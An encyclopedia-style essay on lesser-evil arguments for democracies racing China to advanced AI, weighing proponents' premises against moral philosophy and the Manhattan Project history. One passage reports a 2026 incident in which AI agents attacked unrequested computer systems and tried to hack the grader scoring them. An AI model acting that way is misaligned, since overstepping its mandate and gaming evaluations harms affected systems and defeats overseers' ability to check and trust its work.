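# Lesser-evil arguments for democracies racing authoritarian rivals to advanced AI

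## The argument and its premises

A lesser-evil argument defends a harmful or dangerous act on the ground that it prevents a substantially greater harm. Some company heads, officials and researchers apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They accept that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but argue that democracies should build it quickly because otherwise an authoritarian state might build it first, with worse results. At present, the democracy is usually the United States and the rival is China, though the reasoning would also apply to other pairs of states that distrust each other.

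Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian governments, but that "building it too fast is reckless".

The argument is fairly new. American politicians and executives had spoken of an "AI race" with China for years, but it was often unclear whether they meant anything beyond economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the rise of a stronger claim to 2024. On this view, the first state to build powerful enough AI could determine everyone else's future. He attributes the claim's spread mostly to two essays from that year, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

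### Terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a level between the two, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so "Super Intelligence" in later US government documents may mean no more than AI.

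Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Smaller failures of this type have already happened. In the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" of 2026, according to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

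Compute, the specialised computing capacity on which developers train and run AI models, requires chips and the electricity to power them. Which of the two is scarcer matters a good deal to the argument. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck, and if he is right, export controls can hold a rival back. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the largest projects to run short of power and building capacity before they ran short of chips. On that view China looks much stronger, because over the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

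Racing means developing advanced AI faster than is advisable on safety grounds alone, in order to have it before a rival does. A country can lead without racing if it is ahead at a safe pace. Only the extra speed and any danger it brings need justification.

### The six premises

Proponents seldom set the argument out in full. Its parts are these:

1. Someone will probably build advanced AI soon.
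2. If democracies hold back, an authoritarian rival is likely to be first.
3. Being first brings a decisive or lasting advantage.
4. The rival's success would be much worse than a democratic one, because of the rival's values, its carelessness or both.
5. Racing makes a democratic win much likelier without adding more danger than it removes.
6. No safer course would achieve as much.

Therefore racing is permissible, or even required.

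Premises 1 and 2 concern how likely the feared event is, and premises 3 and 4 concern how bad it would be. A person can accept all four and still reject the conclusion, because a grave threat does not show that a particular response to it works or is less dangerous than the threat. Premises 5 and 6 have to establish that. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute these two premises in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage is what makes racing towards it extremely dangerous.

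Premise 4 combines two fears. If the rival has bad values and keeps control of its AI, the feared result is tyranny, and the choice is between risking tyranny and risking a loss of control. If the rival is careless and loses control of its AI, its values hardly matter. Racing might cause the same catastrophe, so the question becomes which developer is more likely to cause it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner argue mainly from values. When Aschenbrenner mentions a Chinese willingness to take less care, he argues that it could make China faster, which supports premise 2.

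The argument can also conclude either that racing is permissible, meaning a democracy does no wrong by racing, or that it is required, meaning a democracy would do wrong by holding back. The second conclusion is stronger and would need much firmer support for premises 5 and 6.

### What proponents have said

In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI. As Katzke and Futerman quote the essay, the coalition would use AI "to achieve robust military superiority", and Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Mateusz quotes the other half of the plan, which was to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. The proposal rests on premise 3, that a lead in AI converts into power over other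 states, and on the part of premise 4 that concerns values. It also assumes premise 5, that the coalition can win the lead at a tolerable risk.

Aschenbrenner comes closer to arguing for every step. He supports premise 3 with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. For premise 2, he says China could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. For premise 4, he imagines a dictator whose robotic police never disobey, so neither a coup nor a revolt could end the regime. Under premise 6, the obvious candidate for a safer course is an international treaty, which he says "seems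 fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking out of it.

*Situational Awareness* acknowledges that haste is dangerous, but supports premise 5 by arguing that the democracies should hurry now so that they can slow down later. A two-month lead, it argues, would leave them no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let them pause, say for six months, at the most dangerous moment. This works only if hurrying lengthens the lead. If the rival speeds up in response, or steals the results, the democracies will have taken on the risk without gaining any time.

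The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, applied the argument in its 2024 annual report when it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, roughly what this section calls advanced AI. The recommendation presupposes premises 2 and 3. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that most of Washington still wanted only a general technological advantage over China, which they noted a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

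Amodei gave the fullest version of his argument in January 2026. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not follow it, others will do so nearly as fast (premise 1). If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" (premise 2). He adds that each generation of AI helps to design the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead (premise 3). He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because of its surveillance state and technical strength (premise 4), though he puts democracies second and AI companies fourth. He sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because nobody could enforce the agreement (premise 6). On premise 5, his emphasis differs from Aschenbrenner's. He would deny China chips for some years and let the democracies "spend" the time on building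 more carefully, so part of their lead would come from slowing China down rather than from racing.

By November 2026, Amodei had called for a slower pace at the frontier but still thought a halt both infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." That clause depends on premises 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the word "infeasible" adds premise 6. In the same sentence he gave two further reasons, that AI's benefits are great and that people can build it safely, but neither is a lesser-evil reason. If people can build AI safely at the pace he recommends, there is much less evil to excuse. The sentence is an argument against stopping, so a reader can accept it without accepting any particular speed.

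Donald Trump gave a much shorter version in September 2026. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". This states premise 3 and little else of the argument. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also report that he blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", though he accepted that some regulation was needed. Someone who thinks the catastrophe will not happen is not choosing a lesser evil, because he sees only one evil, a Chinese victory.

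Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the stakes. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event in Washington the same month, adding that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes these remarks to dispute them. They express premises 3 and 4 in their most extreme form and make premise 5 irrelevant, because if nothing else matters, no amount of added danger could count against racing. In June Bessent had at least ranked the dangers, and a ranking can be examined and rejected. In that speech, which Seth (2026) covered in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, he placed a Chinese lead above worries about safety and lost jobs, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026).

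### Good for the world, or good for us

Some of these statements are moral claims, some are claims about national advantage, and many could be either. In the moral version, racing is justified because the rival's victory would be worse for people in general, including the rival's own citizens and people in countries outside the race. Amodei reasons this way when he says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. So does Aschenbrenner, who writes that he does not know what the right values are and therefore wants a political order that can correct its errors.

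The self-interest version is that racing benefits the country that races. In July 2026 Trump said that America's goal "must be to dominate the future", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, whom Elgan also quotes, bases the case on the prosperity and safety of the United States. Bessent gave a more modest reason in early October than he had in September. He said that losing the lead would reduce Washington's leverage in its negotiations with Beijing, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

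The self-interested version of the argument needs different premises from the moral one. Premise 4 becomes the claim that the rival's success would be worse for us. This is easy to satisfy even if the rival is not authoritarian, since losing to a decent competitor is also a loss. Premise 5 becomes narrower because it no longer counts risks to foreigners, but it is still needed. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to overpower any army would, if it escaped control, threaten the state that built it, so even a wholly selfish government has to ask whether racing makes it safer. Premise 6 changes most, because an agreement that left both powers secure and neither dominant might achieve everything the moral version requires, but would be a defeat for a government that wants to dominate the future.

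Mateusz finds this ambiguity in the racing literature as a whole. One hidden premise he identifies is that it would be good for the United States to be the first country with a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow world domination. He says advocates either assume that American values are superior or do not care which values would be good for other countries. Only the first position supports a lesser-evil argument, because national interest may well explain why a government races but gives people in other countries no reason to accept the risk.

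### Governments, companies and individuals

The argument also changes depending on who makes it. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp of people within AI safety who believe superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own in-group, such as their company, should be the one to build it. In this kind of reasoning, "we" can refer to a country in the premise and a company in the conclusion.

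A government has the most alternatives, so premise 6 is hardest for it to defend. It can restrict exports, impose rules on all its companies at once and negotiate with the rival. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Within days Trump was rejecting calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. A government may have good reasons to expect such cooperation to fail, but it needs to give them, because its refusal to try is not evidence that nothing safer was available.

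A company has no power to sign treaties, but competition with China still does little to justify its speed if other American firms would build the technology nearly as fast, as Amodei believes. No single American company would then be needed to beat China, so the company has to compare itself with its domestic competitors. Amodei does this when he writes that Anthropic's existence could lower the total danger from AI. Anthropic would do so by setting an example on safety that other firms copy, and Amodei expressly denies that this amounts to rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes a tension, since the example has more influence when the company is in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

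Companies and government have meanwhile each placed responsibility for slowing down on the other. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between firms are legally difficult without government support. Superville and Tang report that David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the executives to "agree not to build it". Bessent likewise said that the companies should slow themselves down, in the same interview in which he insisted that the country could not lose its lead. At the end of September, the White House offered the industry terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

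Premise 1 is strongest for an individual researcher, because the project will almost certainly go on without any one person. Premise 5 is weakest for the same reason, since one person's work hardly makes a democratic win more likely. The researcher must still decide whether to take part. Amodei recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and he stayed because he thought the size of the risk depended on the builders' choices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI. He also takes the Chinese competitor seriously, and told interviewers he hoped that researchers in China, looking at the same problems, would reach the same conclusion and agree to a mutual slowdown. Without that, Superville and Tang quote him as saying, "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous."

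## When a lesser evil justifies imposing a grave risk

Anyone who races to build advanced AI while admitting that it could end in catastrophe needs a justification for endangering other people. Moral philosophers have studied such justifications for decades, mostly through invented cases in which someone can prevent one harm only by causing another. The conditions they set are stricter than the everyday phrase "lesser evil" suggests.

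### Self-defence, consent and lesser evils

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts two cases. In one, a jealous man is trying to murder a victim, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. In the other, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Killing the jealous man is self-defence. On the usual account, he lost his right not to be killed when he attacked, so he has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Only the bystander has a lesser-evil justification, because the workman has done nothing to lose his right and the bystander overrides it to save the five.

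The two justifications also differ in whether harms are added together. David Rodin points out in *Justifying Harm* (2011) that a victim may kill five or even fifty attackers to save her own life, because nobody adds up their deaths and weighs the total against hers. Someone who claims a lesser-evil justification must add up all the harms. Rodin's example is a man who rushes to save an infant from a precipice and knocks down a bystander, bruising his ribs. If the bystander is a surgeon who can no longer operate, the harm to his patients counts too.

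Arguments for racing often sound like appeals to self-defence, and self-defence may justify some measures against the rival. A government that builds AI to dominate other countries has little ground for complaint if they refuse to sell it chips. But a loss of control over AI would also endanger Chinese farmers, American children and people in countries with no AI industry, none of whom has attacked anyone. Exposing them to that danger needs a lesser-evil justification, however bad the rival is.

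Consent would also justify imposing a grave risk. A surgeon does not wrong a patient by operating if the patient has agreed to the risks. An elected government can say with some plausibility that its citizens authorised it to take risks on their behalf, but it cannot say the same of foreigners. An AI company has no such authorisation from anyone.

### How much greater the prevented harm must be

Jeff McMahan writes in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that for an act to be justified as the lesser evil, the harm to an innocent bystander must be "substantially less than the harm the act would prevent". Preventing slightly more harm than the act causes is not enough, because the bystander's right counts in addition to the harm he suffers. If only the harm counted, anyone would be permitted to kill one person to save two.

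For AI, this means the danger racing averts must be much greater than the danger it adds, after weighing each by its likelihood. That is at least arguable if the feared result is permanent tyranny. It is harder to argue if the fear is that a careless rival would lose control of its AI, because racing risks the same disaster. Being slightly more careful than the rival would then not be enough to justify racing, whatever the exact size of the two dangers.

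It helps proponents that nobody who races intends a loss of control, because most philosophers who reject consequentialism, the view that only results matter, think it worse to harm people deliberately than as a side effect. Without that distinction, the strictest moral traditions would reject the argument at once. A 2011 Public Discourse essay on President Truman argues that neither Christ nor later Catholic tradition accepted "lesser evil" thinking. The tradition follows St Paul in holding that one may not do evil so that good may come. But Catholic moralists have long applied this rule to intended harm and allowed unintended harm for a sufficiently grave reason, so even they would have to ask how grave the reason for racing is.

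The fact that the harm is only a possibility helps proponents less. Rodin thinks a lower probability matters a good deal when the threat is water damage to a carpet. But he says it seems permissible to kill a man to stop him playing Russian roulette with someone else's life, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. A one-in-ten chance of killing a person is already a grave risk to impose. However, most of the literature assumes that everyone knows what will happen, and philosophers have only recently begun to work out how the rules change under uncertainty, so applying any of it to AI takes some extrapolation.

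The harm must also be necessary, and McMahan sets a demanding standard for necessity. He imagines ten killers threatening a hundred people. A rescuer can either kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the hundred, or kill just one in a way that is certain to save them but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should accept the slightly lower chance of success and spare the bystanders. If he is right, racing could give democracies their best chance of winning and still not be necessary. A slower programme with a slightly smaller chance of winning could be the better choice if it removed much of the danger to everyone else.

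A government can also weaken its case by giving up less harmful alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun to stop his attacker. Philosophers disagree about whether he may still shoot. Jonas Haeg argues that the victim's earlier choice matters little if the attacker is culpable, but makes the harm harder to justify if the attacker is blameless. Bystanders should presumably have at least as much protection as blameless attackers, so a government that never seriously tried to negotiate has a weaker case when it tells the rest of the world that it had no alternative.

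### Permitted or required

If racing did pass these tests, would a democracy have to race? The usual view of the trolley case is that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not. Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that the bystander must turn it, because doing so is a rescue. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless it would require too great a sacrifice from them or violate someone's rights. A justified diversion does neither, since it overrides the workman's right permissibly and so does not violate it.

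Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer reply that two sets of reasons can balance either exactly or only roughly. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms should take the one that pays slightly more. Someone torn between law and philosophy may remain torn after the law firm raises its offer a little, because the two careers are good in such different ways. They think the choice between saving lives and respecting the workman's right resembles the choice between the two careers. In their example, the bystander may not divert the trolley to save one person, may either divert it or not if he can save between three and eighteen, and must divert it if he can save a hundred. *Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer 2023) and *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon 2023) also defend the usual view.

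The dispute matters for AI because it affects how often governments may choose whether to race. On Frowe's view, racing would nearly always be either required or forbidden. Her exception for cost might still release a democracy from the duty to race, since its own citizens would face a loss of control along with everyone else. On Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's view, a government may either race or decline to in a fairly wide range of cases, and the range widens as the rights at stake become more important.

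### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a much stricter test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may deliberately kill civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an exceptional kind. An ordinary military defeat does not qualify, however close it is, and neither does a horrifying danger that is still far off.

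Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. He thought a Nazi victory was an exceptional danger because it threatened everything decent in human life. The danger was also close in 1940 and 1941, when bombers were almost the only weapon with which Britain could reach Germany, so the bombing might have been defensible then. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, Britain had other ways to avoid defeat, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that point. Walzer rejected the same defence for Hiroshima because Japan posed no comparable threat by 1945, and he didn't think a calculation that the bomb would save lives was enough to justify using it.

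Whether AI meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger depends on what a proponent fears. Aschenbrenner describes a dictatorship that no coup or revolt could ever end, which is plausibly as bad as what Walzer meant. Bessent has also cited a loss of bargaining power in negotiations with Beijing, which is far less serious than the condition requires.

The condition of imminence is harder to meet. Trump says that the United States is ahead, and a country that is ahead will find it difficult to argue that disaster is imminent. Proponents can answer that waiting until the danger is obvious would be too late, because the lead would be gone by then. This answer has some merit, and Walzer himself wrote of nuclear deterrence that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition. But a permanent emergency would excuse dangerous conduct forever, and a danger that is still years away leaves time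 to try something else.

Failing Walzer's test would not show that racing is wrong, because he devised the test for deliberate killing and racing imposes an unintended risk. But if racing fails it, governments cannot claim the justification he thought Britain had for bombing German cities in 1940 just by comparing their rival to Nazi Germany.

### People outside the race

Most of the people who would bear the risk live in neither the United States nor China. If AI escaped human control, a family in Peru would be in as much danger as one in California. It is much less clear what the family in Peru would gain from an American victory.

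*Trolley Problem and Aggression* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Guido Pincione that would make the risk to people outside the racing countries a serious problem. Pincione compares a government to the bystander at the switch. One of his conditions for turning the trolley is that, beforehand, doing so is in the interest of each person it might threaten because it gives each the best chance of survival. An American might accept racing on these terms. A Peruvian family will live under the influence of a foreign power whoever wins, so it has less to gain from who wins and just as much to lose if things go wrong. Amodei's "entente" plan offered other countries a share of AI's benefits, but in return for supporting the coalition.

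The comparison changes if the rival would impose its dictatorship on the whole world. People in weak countries might then suffer first, and they would gain a great deal from an American victory. It also changes if the rival will build the same technology at the same speed regardless, because American racing would then add less to the danger these people already face. Both arguments depend on predictions about the rival, and racing would risk the lives of people in third countries on those predictions without giving them a say.

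On one philosophical view, a lesser-evil justification can fail if the people it is meant to save refuse to be saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case by the philosopher Jonathan Parry in which an aggressor is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose that saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not. Parry argues that if four of the five refuse to be saved, the rescuer may no longer count the benefit to them, and saving the fifth alone cannot justify the death. Proponents of racing count people abroad, including the Chinese public, among those whom a democratic victory would save. On Parry's view, proponents would have to leave out everyone who refuses to be saved in this way. Critics object that this view lets a few people veto the protection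 of many.

Victims of a justified harm may still be owed compensation. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues this for people harmed as a side effect of a military rescue. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that those who authorise the harm and benefit from it must pay if the aggressor will not. By analogy, the winner of an AI race would owe compensation to foreigners whose computer networks its systems had damaged, but compensation would be impossible if the race caused human extinction.

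Philosophers also disagree about whether the workman may resist the bystander who is about to divert the trolley. Frowe thinks the workman may not resist. McMahan thinks the workman may jam the switch without harming the bystander, but may not kill the bystander. A third country that withheld chip-making equipment from both sides would be doing roughly what McMahan allows.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

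The argument so far assumes that racing adds to the danger. Many developers deny this, arguing that the technology will arrive whatever they do. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known case of such reasoning in 1973. In it, George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

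A consequentialist will say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams denied that this was obvious. He thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful. The case shows that a person can be fully replaceable and still have a serious reason not to do the work himself, though it does not prove that George must refuse.

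Jonathan Glover took a consequentialist approach to the problem in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He too begins with a weapons scientist, who admits that his country would do better not to pursue the research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover distinguishes this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He illustrates the second claim with a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, under what he calls the principle of divisibility.

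An AI researcher who brings a dangerous system forward by a few hours therefore cannot use the shortness of that time as an excuse. The researcher might have an excuse if someone else would have done the same work at the same time. But according to lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes no difference to the outcome. If several companies agreed to slow down, one that carried on would be treating the others unfairly whether or not it changed when superintelligence arrived.

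Glover also saw a danger that people would use his reasoning to excuse terrible conduct. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he considered limiting the idea to the few who could handle it. That is no longer possible in AI, where the excuse is common. He also thought that individual refusals can do good indirectly by weakening the social pressure on everyone else.

George fills a post that already exists, so the number of weapons chemists stays the same. A new AI laboratory, by contrast, raises money, trains researchers, shows competitors what is possible and gives them someone to catch. Even if someone would eventually have built the technology anyway, the laboratory may bring it forward and leave less time for safety research. A country can do the same if its programme frightens a rival into starting a larger one. George's colleague also knows who would take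 the job if George refused, whereas a government is only guessing that its rival would build the technology, and the rival can make the same argument about that government.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he rejects the common picture of AI developers who all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, others would probably carry on after any one company stopped, so the lesser-evil argument may be available to that company. But if the company would have raced anyway, it is not acting on that argument.

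### A recent individual case

Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), applied this reasoning to his own career. He was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that AI's medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. He concluded that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will otherwise do it. He added that this justification can be badly misused, for instance by someone who mostly wants a share in the excitement.

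He joined anyway. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought a leading company's ability to set safety norms, study its own models and support regulation outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He also argued that a person can rightly work at a harmful institution if his own work there does enough good, though he granted that by default an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing.

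*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is unusually candid, and it shows how little the lesser-evil argument settles for an individual. Carlsmith's job resembles George's more than founding a new laboratory does, since the company already existed and someone else would have written Claude's specification if he had not. But the good he expects depends on forecasts about how Anthropic will behave under commercial pressure, and he was wary of counting on it to take actions that would cripple it commercially. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would. In the comments, a reader asked why he was willing to hold shares in a company whose safety he would influence. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it, but Glover's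 worry about rationalisation applies even to people who are well aware of the danger.

### One's own act and someone else's

In the argument for racing, a democracy would do the lesser evil itself to prevent a rival from doing the greater one. Most non-consequentialists think causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so racing must achieve more good to be justified. A rival also differs from a trolley, which will certainly hit the five people unless somebody diverts it. A rival government can change its mind, and other governments can deter it or bargain with it.

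However, some philosophers hold that preventing a wrong matters more than preventing an equal harm from natural causes, so a rescuer is justified in doing more damage to save people from a fire set by an arsonist than from one started by lightning. If they are right, the case for preventing tyranny is stronger because tyranny is a wrong as well as a harm.

The distinction is clearest when both sides risk causing the same catastrophe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives one possible reason for dropping out of the race: destroying humanity oneself is unacceptable even if someone else will do it anyway. A consequentialist will find this baffling, since the outcome is the same either way. The argument is stronger if the other side might not destroy humanity after all.

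### Arendt's warning

Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, attacked lesser-evil reasoning in her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She was thinking of officials who kept their posts under the Nazis and said afterwards they had stayed to prevent something worse. She objected that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thought the regime had deliberately used such reasoning to get people to accept one measure after another until they would accept anything.

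Something like this forgetting is visible in AI, though not everywhere. Amodei still writes about the danger at length, but when Trump dismisses it as something that won't happen, he leaves a case for racing with no evil to weigh against it. Anthropic's history is harder to interpret. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors understood the company to have committed to not pushing the frontier of AI, but it now pushes that frontier. He thinks its reluctance was genuine and that other considerations later outweighed it. The change could be forgetting or an honest change of mind.

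A consequentialist can reply to Arendt that forgetting one has chosen an evil is just another bad consequence to weigh. If refusing the lesser evil leads to the greater one, other people suffer the harm, and the refuser's clean conscience does not help them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Arendt's warning rules out all lesser-evil choices. But a consequentialist who takes the forgetting seriously has to guard against it, for example by recording at the start which fact justified the risk and checking whether it is still true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and left when he learned that there would not be one.

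## The Manhattan Project and Joseph Rotblat's departure

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of the scientists who joined it reasoned much as proponents of racing do now. They expected the weapon to be terrible, but thought it would be far worse if a dictatorship had it first. Nazi Germany, the dictatorship they feared, turned out not to be building one. Because the archives are open, historians can date fairly closely when people on the project learned this and see what they did next.

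### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. The following July, the refugee physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. According to the Nuclear Museum, they wanted to warn Belgium against selling uranium to Germany, and Einstein dictated a letter to the Belgian ambassador. So their first idea was to keep the material from a rival, which is also the aim of today's export controls on AI chips.

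Rotblat, who was Polish, had thought of a bomb that February, after his own experiments showed that fission releases neutrons that might split more atoms. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German physicists would have fewer scruples. In August 1939 he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, that Wertenstein could find no mistake in his rough calculations. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany invaded Poland days later. By November Rotblat was in Liverpool, proposing bomb research to James Chadwick,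 who had discovered the neutron.

Rotblat's justification was narrower than the one proponents of racing give. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. He wrote in a 1985 essay that he "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans" (quoted in Miller 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). This kind of deterrence doesn't require dominating other countries after the race, or even winning it, since a bomb built shortly after the enemy's may still deter him. The justification also depends on there being a German bomb to deter.

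Rotblat later thought the reasoning had been poor from the start. He wrote that Hitler, if he had had a bomb, would very likely have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker, even if Germany suffered retaliation. If that is right, an Allied bomb would have been useless for deterrence, the only purpose Rotblat accepted. Someone else could conclude from the same premise that the Allies needed to finish their bomb first and use it.

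### What the Allies knew, and when

The historian of science Alex Wellerstein writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, though it also suited Compton, who wanted his own programme to go faster.

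Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but he misjudged what they would do with it. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would cost more than they could afford and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued small-scale research, mostly on reactors. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1994) gives a different explanation, that the German physicists agreed among themselves to play down the bomb so that Hitler would not get one. Historians have long disputed this, and Wellerstein attributes the decision to cost and risk.

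The British realized before the Americans that the threat of a German bomb was small. The Federation's newsletter dates this to the summer of 1943 and adds that British scientists made no great effort to alert their American colleagues. Wellerstein dates it to the end of that year. British intelligence had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements suspiciously easily, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. It passed its conclusion to the Americans.

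General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944. He agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. The next month Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race. Wellerstein takes the change of tense as a sign that Stimson was by then using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

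The Alsos mission confirmed this. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. In late November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that "Germany had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, by which time the Allies had captured the German equipment and the people who ran it.

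When the Allies knew that Germany posed no nuclear threat therefore depends on how much proof one asks for. Preston (2017) writes that they did not know until shortly before Germany surrendered, because each source of intelligence gave only a fragment of the picture. That is fair if knowing requires proof, but they had a well-founded judgement more than a year earlier. Groves insisted on proof. The prospect of a German bomb was, as Wellerstein remarks, so unbearable that Groves could use even slight uncertainty to justify almost anything.

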